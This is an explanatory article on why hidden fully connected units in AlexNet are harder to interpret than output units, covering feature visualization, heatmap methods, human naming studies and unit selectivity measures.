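# Why hidden fully connected units in image classifiers are harder to interpret than output units

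## What is a fully connected unit, and why does an output unit come with a name?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category from a fixed list. Many classifiers are neural networks, which perform simple arithmetic in a series of layers. Their numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs. Each layer consists of units, which many papers call neurons. A unit combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, its activation. In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every output of the previous layer.

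People trying to understand an image classifier often start by asking what makes a single unit respond. For units in the last layer, the obvious first answer is a named class, such as "leopard", because training ties each output unit to one. Hidden units, which are in the earlier layers, have no names, so researchers have to work out what they detect, if they detect anything describable, from the images that activate them. Hidden units in fully connected layers are particularly hard to interpret.

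### One photograph through AlexNet

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the network now called AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). They trained it to tell apart 1,000 categories of images, using about 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection of web images that people had sorted into categories. Far better classifiers have appeared since, but researchers have examined AlexNet's fully connected units most closely, so it serves as the running example.

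The network takes a 224-by-224-pixel crop of a test photograph of a leopard, with three colour values per pixel. The first layer, conv1, passes 96 filters over the crop. Each filter is a block of weights that covers an 11-by-11-pixel patch. It multiplies the patch's pixel values by its weights, adds up the results, then moves four pixels along. After training, these filters respond to edges at various angles and to blobs of colour. Four more convolutional layers repeat the operation, each on the output of the layer before. After the first, second and fifth layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid and makes the exact position of a feature matter less.

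The fifth layer, conv5, has 256 filters, each of which produces a 6-by-6 grid of numbers after pooling. The network joins these grids into one list, which the three fully connected layers work from. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), Zeiler and Fergus give the length of this list for a close variant of AlexNet as 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers.

| Layer | Numbers it outputs | What each unit receives | Named target in training |
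|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 9,216 after pooling | a 3-by-3 patch of the previous layer's grid | none |
| fc6 | 4,096 | all 9,216 numbers from conv5 | none |
| fc7 | 4,096 | all 4,096 numbers from fc6 | none |
| fc8 | 1,000 | all 4,096 numbers from fc7 | one class per unit |

"Deeper" has two meanings in this literature. From here on, it means further from the output, so fc6 is deeper than fc7, and fc7 is deeper than fc8. Many papers instead count layers from the image, which makes fc8 the deepest.

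A unit in fc6 or fc7 computes

h_j = max(0, Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j)

where x_i is the i-th number from the layer before, w_ji is the weight that unit j gives it, and b_j is a constant called the bias. Take a unit with only two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of −1. Inputs of 3 and 1 give 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the unit's activation is 4. Inputs of 1 and 3 give 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, which the max turns into 0. The unit stays silent unless the evidence for whatever it detects outweighs the evidence against by enough to overcome the bias.

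A convolutional unit uses the same formula with different inputs. In conv5, the sum runs over a small patch, and the network applies the same weights at each of 13 × 13 positions, so one filter amounts to 169 copies of one detector. Researchers usually treat the whole filter as a single unit. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, count 256 units in conv5 this way. When a unit fires, the position of the active copy shows roughly which part of the photograph activated it. A unit in fc6 has only one copy, with a separate weight for each of its 9,216 inputs, and its activation does not show which part of the photograph caused it.

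During training, Krizhevsky and colleagues also applied dropout to fc6 and fc7, setting each hidden unit's output to zero with probability one half for each photograph. A unit therefore could not depend on particular other units being active, and had to be useful alongside many random subsets of them.

The units of fc8 compute the same kind of weighted sum. The 2012 paper describes the max(0, ·) step as following every layer, but standard implementations leave it off fc8, so its scores, called logits, can be negative. For the leopard photograph, the five highest-scoring classes were all cats.

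### Where the names come from

A further step, the softmax, turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities. If z_k is the logit of output unit k, then

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_c exp(z_c)

with the sum running over all the classes. Every p_k is positive and together they add up to 1. With only three classes, leopard, jaguar and snow leopard, and logits of 4, 3 and 1, the probabilities come to 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

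Every training photograph has a label, which the training program writes as a list of 1,000 numbers in which y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses a clothing example to explain why the network doesn't simply output a class number. If T-shirt is class 1, trousers class 2 and ankle boot class 10, the squared-error penalty for confusing a T-shirt with a boot is 81 times the penalty for confusing it with trousers, only because of how somebody numbered the list. Giving each class its own output avoids this problem and lets a single unit stand for a single class.

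Training then needs a measure of how wrong the probabilities are. AlexNet's is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −Σ_k y_k log p_k

All but one of the y_k are zero, so L is −log p_t, where t is the true class. Krizhevsky and colleagues describe the equivalent goal of maximizing the average log-probability of the correct label. In the three-class example, if the animal is a leopard, the loss is −log 0.705, or about 0.35.

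What matters for the names is how this loss changes when one logit changes. Substituting the softmax into the loss gives

L = log Σ_c exp(z_c) − z_t

The derivative of the first term with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) / Σ_c exp(z_c), which is p_k again. The second term contributes −1 if k is the true class and nothing otherwise. So

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − y_k

The error at an output unit is the predicted probability minus the label. For the leopard photograph, the errors are 0.705 − 1 = −0.295 for leopard, 0.260 for jaguar, and 0.035 for snow leopard. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, so it raises the leopard score on this photograph and lowers the other two. It lowers the jaguar score more than the snow leopard score because the jaguar error is larger.

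The y_k in that expression is a labelled target, the value that the training data specify for this unit on this image. Training pushes the leopard unit's output up on every photograph labelled "leopard" and down on all the others. Nothing else makes it the leopard unit. Its weights start out random, like those of every other unit, and if the classes had been listed in a different order, the same unit would have had a different name.

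Training, however, determines only how high the leopard logit should be relative to the other logits, not its absolute level, because adding 10 to all 1,000 logits leaves every probability unchanged. A high leopard logit alone does not mean the network classifies the image as a leopard, since the jaguar logit may be higher.

A hidden unit has no y_j. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which made this way of training widely known, describes hidden units as ones whose "actual or desired states are not specified by the task". Training shapes such a unit only by its usefulness to the outputs, through a weighted sum of the errors of the units it feeds. Exchanging two units in fc7, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, would leave every probability the same, because fc8 would add up the same terms in another order. But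 if the leopard and school bus units in fc8 were exchanged and the list of class names stayed the same, the classifier would label leopards as school buses.

A unit without a target can still be interpretable. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. The network received a person and a relationship ("Colin", "has aunt") and had to activate the output unit for the right relative. Each person had a separate input and output unit, and the data contained no labels for nationality or generation. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network got the remaining four right. The researchers could also say what several of its hidden units did. One mostly separated English people from Italians, another encoded the generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family.

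They could read this off the weights because each of those hidden units had 24 inputs, and each stood for a named person. This doesn't work in AlexNet, where a unit in fc7 takes its input from 4,096 units that have no names.

Together, the fc7 activations already carry information about an image's class. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared test photographs with training photographs by their pattern of activation across all 4,096 units. The closest matches for photographs of a dog and an elephant showed the same kind of animal, in a variety of poses and with little pixel-by-pixel resemblance to the test photograph. This comparison uses the whole layer, so it doesn't show what any single unit contributes.

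### What it means to interpret a unit

Interpreting a unit means giving a description that predicts when it fires. For example, "This unit detects Monarch butterflies" predicts that the unit will respond strongly to untested photographs that contain a Monarch, and weakly or not at all to those that don't. The prediction can fail because the unit doesn't respond to a Monarch (a miss) or because it responds strongly to something else (a false alarm).

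Gale and colleagues recorded unit 1199 of fc6 while AlexNet processed 721,536 photographs, all of which it classified correctly. Of the 60 photographs that activated the unit most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, but naming the unit from those 60 alone would be misleading. The full set contained 1,241 photographs of Monarchs. Their activations were spread over the unit's entire range, and 72 were exactly zero. At the threshold that best separated Monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the photographs above it showed something else.

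That last figure sounds worse than it is, because only about one photograph in 580 showed a Monarch, so even a modest share of the other photographs will outnumber them. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes, which seems right. The unit does favour Monarchs, but the description "Monarch butterfly" is still a poor guide to how it will respond to the next image.

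A description can also pick out the wrong part of the picture. Zeiler and Fergus show a filter in their fifth layer for which the image patches that activate it most strongly have foreground objects with little in common. They traced the activation back to the pixels responsible and found that it depended on the grass in the background.

An output unit's label fixes what the unit should respond to, but we still have to observe what it does respond to. On the 2012 validation photographs, a single AlexNet gave its highest probability to the wrong class 40.7% of the time, and in 18.2% of cases the right class was not among its top five. Some of these errors are due to ambiguous photographs, such as those labelled "grille" and "cherry" that Krizhevsky and colleagues reproduce, where it is unclear which object the photographer had in mind. Still, a person who predicted the behaviour of output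 units from their names alone would be wrong fairly often.

The name can also be too narrow. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, studied the "grocery store" output unit in a near-copy of AlexNet and found that it is excited by both shopfronts and scenes with a cashier and rows of fruit and vegetables. When they synthesized images to excite this unit, the network classified some of them as "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second. This happened because people had labeled pictures of nothing but apples or artichokes as "grocery store" in the training set. The unit learned to detect what was in the images with that label, which only partly matches the ordinary meaning of the words.

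So an output unit's name is an unusually good hypothesis about the unit, and it is easy to check because ImageNet supplies 50,000 labeled validation photographs. A hidden unit has no name, so someone has to come up with a hypothesis before testing it.

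## How do researchers guess what a hidden unit detects?

Introductions to neural networks often use the example of a small network that reads handwritten digits, and often suggest that its hidden units detect parts of digits. One unit might respond to a loop and another to a long stroke. The output unit for 9 would then only have to detect a loop with a stroke below it.

3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, a lesson from an online channel for animated mathematics, describes a fully connected network that takes a 28-by-28-pixel image and has two hidden layers of 16 units each, followed by ten output units, one per digit. The hope is that units in the first hidden layer detect short edges and those in the second combine edges into loops and lines. A unit could detect an edge by giving positive weights to the pixels along it and negative weights to the pixels on either side. It would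 then give a high score to a thin bright line but not to a large bright blob.

3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* examines the first hidden layer of a trained digit classifier. Each unit in that layer has one weight per pixel, so its 784 weights can be displayed as an image. These images looked almost random, with some loose blobs and none of the expected edges. The network still classified about 96% of new digits correctly, but it also classified an image of random noise as a 5 with high confidence.

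This was an informal look at one small network, and its 96% accuracy suggests that weights that look random to a person can still be useful. Still, the explanation about edges and loops was wrong, even though it was plausible and the network worked.

In AlexNet, the weights of an fc6 unit don't form a picture, because they apply to the outputs of conv5 filters rather than to pixels. Researchers mostly guess what the unit detects from its responses, either by finding real images that excite it or by constructing artificial ones.

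### Real images that excite the unit

To find real images, researchers run a large set of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation on each, and look at the photographs with the highest activations. Many papers show the top nine. Neuroscientists used a similar method in the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex and found a cell that responded to edges (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*).

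The method is simple and has the advantage of using real images, but a photograph contains many things at once. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a lawn mower on grass. If every lawn mower in the collection stands on grass, the collection may not contain an image that would show whether the unit responds to the mower or the grass.

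The top nine images can also be too narrow a sample. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, describe a conv5 filter whose top nine images all show dog faces. When they pointed a webcam at a scene with a flowered blanket, the same filter responded to the flowers, even though none of its top nine images contains a flower.

### Images made to excite the unit

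The alternative is activation maximization, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced in 2009. It starts from an image of random noise and calculates, for every pixel, whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the unit's activation. It changes all the pixels a little in the helpful direction and repeats. If x is the image, a(x) the unit's activation and η the size of the step, each round replaces x with

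x + η ∂a/∂x

Here the weights stay fixed and the image changes, which is the reverse of training.

The earlier two-input unit, with weights of 2 and −1, shows how this works and how it goes wrong. Its activation was 4 for inputs of 3 and 1. The derivatives are equal to the weights, so a step of size 1 changes the inputs to 5 and 0 and raises the activation to 9. The next step changes the inputs to 7 and −1 and raises the activation to 14. The procedure puts no limits on the inputs, so they can become unrealistic.

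Each input image to Yosinski and colleagues' near-copy of AlexNet has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 colour values. Changing every value slightly in the direction that raises a unit's activation can make the activation very large without producing a recognizable object. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows one such image, which the network classifies as a bell pepper but which looks like coloured noise to a person.

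It is less clear why the result is fine-grained noise in particular. Yosinski and colleagues suggest an explanation based on conv1. In one experiment, the five conv1 filters for the coarsest edges had an average activation of 90, while the five for the finest edges averaged 5.4. Later units may need larger weights on the fine-edge filters to use both kinds of information. Those weights also multiply the derivatives passed back to the pixels, so the procedure would favour fine patterns. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, attributes much of the noise to pooling and to filters that move several pixels at a time, since both leave checkerboard patterns in the derivatives. Both explanations are tentative, and both could be right.

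### Keeping the images natural

To get readable images, researchers subtract a penalty from the activation. They look for the image

x* = argmax_x [a(x) − R(x)]

where R(x) is large for images that look unnatural. "Argmax" means the image at which the expression in brackets is highest. The penalty expresses an assumption about what images normally look like, which the literature calls an image prior. Without it, the search treats every possible grid of pixels as equally acceptable, and almost all possible grids look like noise.

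In practice, Yosinski and colleagues altered the image directly after each step to make it a little more natural, instead of calculating R. They shrank all the pixel values slightly to keep a few extreme pixels from dominating, and blurred the image every few steps to remove fine noise. They could also set the faintest pixels and those that contributed least to the activation to zero, so that only the main object remained. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four. They report that with these four, one can guess an output unit's class from its images in nearly every case.

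The researchers made that judgement themselves rather than asking independent viewers. They also chose the settings by looking for images they could recognize. This is reasonable if the aim is to produce images people can interpret, but some of the clarity comes from the selection.

Penalties like these only control local properties such as smoothness. An image for "bell pepper" may be smooth and well coloured but still consist of scattered pieces of pepper. In May 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the hand-designed penalty with a second neural network, called a generator, that was trained to produce images.

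The generator takes a list of 4,096 numbers, laid out like the activations of fc6, and produces an image. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained it to reconstruct photographs from their fc6 activations. They compared each reconstruction with the original, and used a further network, trained to distinguish generated images from real ones, to push the results towards realism. To visualize a unit, the researchers search over the generator's input instead of over pixels. If G(y) is the image that the generator draws from the list y, they look for

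y* = argmax_y [a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖]

where ‖y‖ measures the size of the numbers in the list and λ is a small constant, 0.005. They also keep each number within the range that it normally takes for real photographs. The generator can hardly draw noise, so the search is confined to fairly realistic pictures, and changing one number in the list can change a whole object.

The images look much better, but the generator might be responsible for what appears in them. To check, the researchers trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 normal ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered ones. They made the altered classes by cutting photographs into quarters and reassembling them in random order for the first classifier, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring the photographs for the third. With the same generator, they got mostly normal images for the normal classes, and scrambled, miscoloured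 or blurred images for the altered ones. The generator therefore doesn't make every image look like a normal photograph.

Sometimes the search produces a patch of fur instead of a whole dog, or a school bus half out of the frame. The researchers suspected that this reflects the training photographs, and found that only 2% of those labelled "school bus" showed the bus in a standard view. When they moved the standard-view photographs into their own class and trained a new network, the images for the new output unit showed a whole bus with wheels and windows.

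Those checks work well for output units because the researchers knew what the training images looked like. Nobody has that information for a hidden unit. The generator also draws the faces of people and animals badly. And the researchers found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a unit and how recognizable it was, so a clear picture isn't a sign that the search has found a better stimulus.

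### A hidden unit that is easy to read

Some hidden units do have a simple description. The best-known example in this network is conv5 filter 151, which Yosinski and colleagues identified as a face detector. None of the 1,000 ImageNet classes is "face", although many of the photographs contain faces. The nine images that activate the filter most all show human faces. It also responded to a cat's face in front of the webcam and to lions' faces in a photograph.

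With the webcam, the researchers could test this guess on more than a few pictures by moving around, changing the lighting or holding up other objects. The filter kept responding to the face at various sizes and in various poses. They found other conv4 and conv5 filters that respond to text, flowers and fruit. They argue that training produces detectors for such things, without being given labels for them, because they are useful partial evidence for many classes. For instance, a face may help to identify a class of object that people often wear or hold.

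The fully connected layers were less stable. When the webcam showed a scene without any of the 1,000 classes, camera noise alone noticeably changed the output probabilities, and fc6 and fc7 were similarly sensitive. Synthesized images were also much more varied for fc6 than for conv5. Yosinski and colleagues think this means that units in later layers respond to the same thing across larger changes in its appearance. But they chose the examples by hand, and the variety could also mean that each unit responds to several different things.

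### Separating a unit's facets

If a unit responds to several kinds of image, ordinary activation maximization may produce only one of them, or an unhelpful mixture. Red and green peppers both excite the "bell pepper" unit, and one part of the picture may develop towards red while another develops towards green. In the multifaceted feature visualization paper, Nguyen and colleagues tried to deal with this by giving the search a different starting image for each facet. For a unit in fc6, the method works as follows:

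1. Take the 1,000 photographs that activate the unit most out of the 50,000 in the validation set, which is the top 2%.
2. Record the activations of all 4,096 units in fc6 for each photograph.
3. Reduce each list of 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of units along which the photographs differ most.
4. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep photographs with similar activations close together.
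5. Divide the map into 10 clusters with k-means, which assigns each photograph to the nearest of 10 centres and moves the centres until the groups settle.
6. In each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest the centre, pixel by pixel.
7. Run activation maximization from each average image.

This gives ten images per unit. The average is blurry, but it supplies a general arrangement of colours, such as blue above green, and the search fills in the details. The researchers choose the number of clusters, so ten images don't mean that the unit has ten facets.

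The clusters also depend on all of fc6, not just the unit under study. Sharks and trucks will fall into different clusters because the whole layer responds to them differently, but they may still excite this unit for the same reason.

The results for convolutional layers were consistent with the usual view of these layers. Units in conv1 and conv2 had no noticeably different facets. From conv3 on, the facets differed in rotation and colour, then in the number of objects, and eventually in the type of scene. But the images for units in fc6 and fc7 often seemed to combine quite different objects, which Nguyen and colleagues believed nobody had reported before.

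### The turtle with goggles

The main example is fc6 unit 22. Its synthesized images look like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, or a turtle wearing goggles. The 15 photographs that activate it most include turtles, divers, whales and sharks. A reasonable guess at this point is that the unit detects "something underwater".

The guess fits less well further down the list, because the clusters from the top 1,000 photographs also contain bells, human faces and trucks. When Nguyen and colleagues started the search from an average of faces or of vehicles, it still ended at nearly the same goggled turtle. For another fc6 unit, the search produced a yellow dog, apparently blended with a bathtub, whether it started from a white photocopier or a truck.

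The method itself may have produced the blend. If a cluster contains both divers and turtles, its average image is a mixture, and the search may only sharpen it. Using more clusters might separate the turtles from the divers. But this doesn't explain why the search arrives at the same blend when it starts from faces or vehicles. Nguyen and colleagues also tested output units by starting from mixtures of two photographs of the same class, such as a close-up of ostrich heads and a distant view of ostriches on a plain. The search usually produced one kind of picture or the other, not a hybrid. If fc6 units behave the same way, a mixed starting image isn't enough to produce a turtle with goggles.

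The "underwater" reading fits the top 15 photographs well, and detecting underwater scenes would be of obvious use because many ImageNet classes are found in water. But the reading doesn't fit the bells and trucks that are also in the unit's top 2%. The unit may respond to them less strongly than to sharks, but a description that leaves them out is incomplete.

Perhaps the unit responds to a round outline, roughly the shape of a pair of goggles, and not to water. Diving masks, bells, heads and truck wheels all contain one. The unit would then be quite simple, and its images would seem varied only because we sort pictures by object instead of by shape. If this is right, clocks and dinner plates should excite the unit too.

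The unit could also actually respond to several unrelated things. All 4,096 units in fc7 receive its output, and they may use it for many different classes. A correct description would then be a list whose items need not have anything in common.

Finally, the unit may be one part of a distributed code, in which a pattern of activity across many units represents a concept. Its activation might then have no meaning on its own, just as the third letter of a word has none. This reading overlaps with the amalgam reading, because a unit that takes part in the patterns for turtles, bells and trucks would look like an amalgam if examined alone.

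### Why tracing the activation back did not help

The next step is to find which part of each photograph activates the unit. If it is the water, the unit more likely detects underwater scenes, and if it is the mask, the unit more likely detects round outlines. Nguyen and colleagues tried two methods for finding this part.

One method was deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus had used to find the filter that depended on grass. It starts with a unit's activation on a photograph and works backwards through the layers to the pixels, undoing each operation as far as possible. For the fc6 and fc7 units, the resulting images were too noisy for the researchers to identify the important regions.

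The other was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which produces a heatmap. It divides the unit's activation among its inputs according to how much each contributed, then divides each input's share among that input's own inputs, and so on back to the pixels. In the simplest version, if one input contributes 6 and another contributes 2, the first receives three quarters of the amount being divided and the second receives one quarter. Pixels with large shares appear bright on the heatmap.

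For unit 22, the bright pixels followed the outlines of divers, sharks, turtles, a bell, human heads and car wheels. This only weakly supports the idea that the unit detects round outlines. A unit that detected divers and bells as separate objects, or contributed to a distributed code for them, would presumably also depend on their outlines, because outlines are a large part of what makes an object recognizable.

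A heatmap shows where the evidence is in one photograph. The proposed explanations differ on what the evidence in different photographs has in common, and they mostly predict the same bright pixels. To tell them apart, someone would need images for which the explanations predict different responses from the unit, such as a ring on a plain background or a stretch of water with nothing round in it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it is unclear exactly what the unit detects, and they reach the same conclusion for many other units in fc6 and fc7.

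### The same method on output units

The "restaurant" unit in fc8 also responds to images that look very different from one another. Some of its facets are dining rooms, by day and by night, and others are close-ups of plates of food. Here the search stays near its starting image, so it produces a dining room when it starts from an average of dining rooms, and likewise for plates. All of the results fit the label "restaurant".

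The label partly influences this comparison, though. If the same unit were in fc6 and had no name, someone who saw its images of furnished rooms and bowls of soup might well call it a mixture of "interior" and "food". We see one concept because we already have a word that covers both. Some hidden units could have equally coherent facets, but nobody has thought of a word that covers them.

The "ostrich" unit's results are more mixed. Many photographs of leopards and lizards strongly activate it, and its clusters include one of other birds and one made up mostly of wild dogs, cows and giraffes. The procedure accounts for some of this. The validation set contains only 50 photographs per class, so even a perfect ostrich detector would have at least 950 photographs with other labels in its top 1,000. But it doesn't account for all of it, because Nguyen and colleagues report that even an output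 unit's top nine photographs usually include at least one from another class.

The same arithmetic applies to hidden units. Some of the bells and trucks in the clusters for unit 22 may be there only because the researchers looked at so many photographs. If a hidden unit detected something as rare as a single ImageNet class, most of its top 1,000 photographs would be near misses.

When the search for the ostrich unit starts from the average of the dogs, cows and giraffes, it moves away from them and produces ostriches. The search for unit 22 behaved the same way when it started from faces or vehicles and produced a goggled turtle. We conclude that the ostrich unit detects ostriches and that the giraffes are partial matches. The same behaviour looks mysterious in unit 22, mainly because nobody knows what the final image shows.

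So convergence on one image is weak evidence that a hidden unit is an amalgam. If anything, it suggests that the unit has a single preferred pattern. Better evidence is that the pattern seems to combine unrelated objects, which the ostrich images don't. Some hidden units, like the ostrich unit, show no sign of a blend. Nguyen and colleagues mention cases in which the search always ended at an arch, or at a bird resembling a quail.

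### Later feature visualization

The generator of May 2016 made it possible to test whether the blends came from poor images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared its images with those from the multifaceted method, unit by unit, and found that both often showed a unit detecting the same thing. The colours and textures improved, but units in fc6 and fc7 still appeared to blend objects. The same was true of a second AlexNet, trained to recognize 205 types of place instead of ImageNet's classes. The blends are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one set of classes or one image prior, although both networks have the same architecture.

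*Feature Visualization* used GoogLeNet, a later image classifier, and a simpler way of finding facets. Instead of clustering photographs, its authors synthesize several images at once and reward them for being different from one another. They measure similarity by which filters in a layer are active together. For each image they calculate

G_ij = Σ_p f_i(p) f_j(p)

where f_i(p) is the activation of filter i at position p. If stripes and green occur in the same places, the entry for the "stripes" and "green" filters is large. Two images with similar tables of these numbers have similar textures, and the search receives a penalty for them.

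Penalising similarity between the images corrected one wrong guess. The ordinary image for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. With the penalty, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. The penalty can also mislead, because it sometimes adds unrelated details, including eyes, to make the images differ.

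Another GoogLeNet unit responded to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. This unit is in a convolutional layer, where each unit receives input from only part of the image. So a unit doesn't need to be fully connected, like those in fc6 and fc7, to respond to a strange mixture, though full connection could still make such mixtures more common.

The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues adds a complaint about the objective itself. An image that excites one unit may excite a neighbouring unit even more. Images made for the output unit "hartebeest", a kind of antelope, also tend to excite "impala", another antelope. They propose to maximize the unit's activation relative to the rest of its layer:

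a_i − log Σ_j exp(a_j)

which is the logarithm of the softmax. Imagine a layer with only those two units. One image gives hartebeest 12 and impala 13, and another gives them 10 and 5. The ordinary objective prefers the first image, because 12 is more than 10. The new one prefers the second, with a score of about −0.01 against −1.31.

For a hidden unit, a relative objective would mean searching for inputs that excite it more than any other unit in its layer, which is stricter than searching for inputs that excite it at all. *Feature Visualization* is less favorable to relative objectives. It reports better-looking images of output classes from maximizing raw logits than from maximizing class probabilities, and notes that a search can raise a class's probability just by suppressing the alternatives. If a hidden concept depends on several units firing together, making one of them stand out might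 also remove the concept researchers want to see.

The survey acknowledges that a strong image prior increases the risk that a feature in the picture comes from the prior and not from the network. It adds that concepts may be spread over many units, in which case groups of units may be more promising to study than single ones.

They also describe a case in which synthesized images led to a guess that could be checked. They searched for images that would make a captioning program produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches and trees but no birds, which suggested the program had come to associate branches with birds. To test this, they edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The program's caption still mentioned a bird.

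## How much harder are hidden units to read than output units?

The goggled turtle comes from a single unit, and the researchers who described it chose which units to show. Finding out how common such cases are requires showing the images for many units to people with no stake in the answer and counting how often they recognize anything. Gale and colleagues did this for AlexNet's hidden and output units.

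### Asking people to name the images

They tested 3,299 units: 995 of the 1,000 units in fc8 (they left out five by mistake), all 256 filters in conv5, and a random half of fc6 (2,048 units). For each unit, they synthesized 100 images with a later version of the generator method and arranged them in a ten-by-ten panel.

Five or six paid volunteers looked at each panel. They said whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common and, if so, gave it a simple name, such as "fish" rather than "goldfish". Practice examples taught them to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, a shape or a texture. The table shows how often they said yes, how many units got a "yes" from at least 80% of their viewers, and how often the viewers' name for those units matched the class of the photograph that activates the unit most.

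| Layer | Panels | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Name matches top photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| fc8 | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

Viewers consistently saw an object for about 590 of the 995 output units, but only about 63 of the 2,048 units in fc6 and 11 of the 256 in conv5. By this measure, an output unit is about 19 times as likely to be readable as a unit in fc6.

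Conv5 does about as badly as fc6, at 4.3% against 3.1%. The standard errors are 1.3 and 0.4 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. This is the more surprising result, because conv5 units each respond to a limited part of the image and should do much better than fc6 units if full connection were the main obstacle. On this test, hidden units are much harder to interpret than output units, and full connection makes hardly any difference. Gale and colleagues didn't collect ratings for fc7, so this conclusion rests on one of the two hidden fully connected layers.

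The two hidden layers could still be failing for different reasons. Viewers were asked whether they could see a common object, so the correct answer for a conv5 filter that responds to fur or a grid pattern was "no", even though the filter may be easy to describe. Many people would also answer "no" for an fc6 unit that blends a turtle with a diver. The answers therefore can't distinguish units that detect something simpler than an object from units that detect a mixture.

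The test also misses some meaningful units. Every output unit stands for a named class, yet about 41% of them missed the 80% mark, presumably because the generator drew the class badly or the viewers didn't recognize it. If the test missed meaningful hidden units at the same rate, about 5% of fc6 units would be meaningful instead of 3%. The generator may be worse at drawing what hidden units detect, but it would have to be far worse to explain the whole difference between hidden and output units.

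A few hidden units were easy to read. Viewers described the images for fc6 unit 319 as green peppers or apples, which the researchers counted as the same broad category, and the photograph that activated it most showed a Granny Smith apple. Everyone saw an object in the images for conv5 unit 183, and the label was "dogs". The photograph that activated this unit most showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor". The class matched to a unit evidently depends on whether one uses the single highest activation or the average for each class.

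### Measuring how selective a unit is

Gale and colleagues compared several such measures on 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7, using the same 721,536 photographs as for unit 1199. These measures need no viewers, only activations and class labels. The main ones are:

- **Precision.** Take the 60 photographs that activate the unit most and find the largest share that belongs to a single class.
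- **Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS).** Compare the unit's average activation for a class, μ_A, with its average for all other photographs, μ_¬A, by calculating (μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A). Averages of 9 and 1 give 0.8.
- **Informedness.** Choose a threshold, and add the share of the class above it (recall) to the share of all other photographs below it (specificity), then subtract 1. A unit that responds at random scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1. The researchers try every class and every threshold and keep the highest value.
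- **Localist selectivity.** Check whether every photograph in one class activates the unit more than any photograph outside it. The answer is yes or no.

No hidden unit was localist. The closest was fc7 unit 255, which 8% of the Monarch butterfly photographs activated more strongly than any photograph of anything else did.

Unit 1199 of fc6, which favours Monarchs, shows how far the other measures can diverge. Its precision is 0.98, its CCMAS is 0.92 and its informedness is 0.82. But its top 60 photographs include only 59 of the 1,241 Monarchs, a recall of about 5%. The other 1,182 don't affect its precision, which would be just as high if none of them had activated the unit.

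CCMAS has a related weakness. A unit could respond to one photograph of a leopard and to no other photograph, even of other leopards. Its average activation outside the class would be 0, so its CCMAS for leopards would be 1, the highest possible score. Real units come close to this. The highest CCMAS of any hidden unit was 0.94, for fc7 unit 31, but only 11 of the 100 photographs that activated it most belonged to the class. For fc6 unit 582, which scored 0.93, only one of the top 100 did.

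The average CCMAS is 0.49 in conv5 and about 0.85 in fc6 and fc7, but this gap overstates how much more selective the fully connected units are. Many of them are inactive for most photographs (unit 1199 is inactive for more than four fifths), which keeps their average activation for other classes low and raises the score for almost any class that sometimes activates the unit. The average score for a unit's second-best class is 0.82 in fc6 and 0.83 in fc7, hardly lower than for the best. Unit 0 of fc7 scores 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but the most common class among the photographs that activate it most is "orangutan", at 14%.

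The measures also agree poorly across units. Precision and CCMAS correlate at 0.38, and each correlates with informedness at about 0.15. A claim that a hidden layer contains "highly selective units" therefore means little without the name of the measure.

### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

The highest informedness of any hidden unit was 0.91, again for Monarchs. That sounds like a good detector. A unit would reach this score with, for example, a recall of 96% and a specificity of 95%, since 0.96 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.91. Applied to the 721,536 photographs, those rates give:

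- 96% of the 1,241 Monarchs, or about 1,191 photographs, above the threshold
- 5% of the 720,295 other photographs, or about 36,015, above the threshold
- 36,015 out of 37,206, or about 97%, of the photographs above the threshold showing something else

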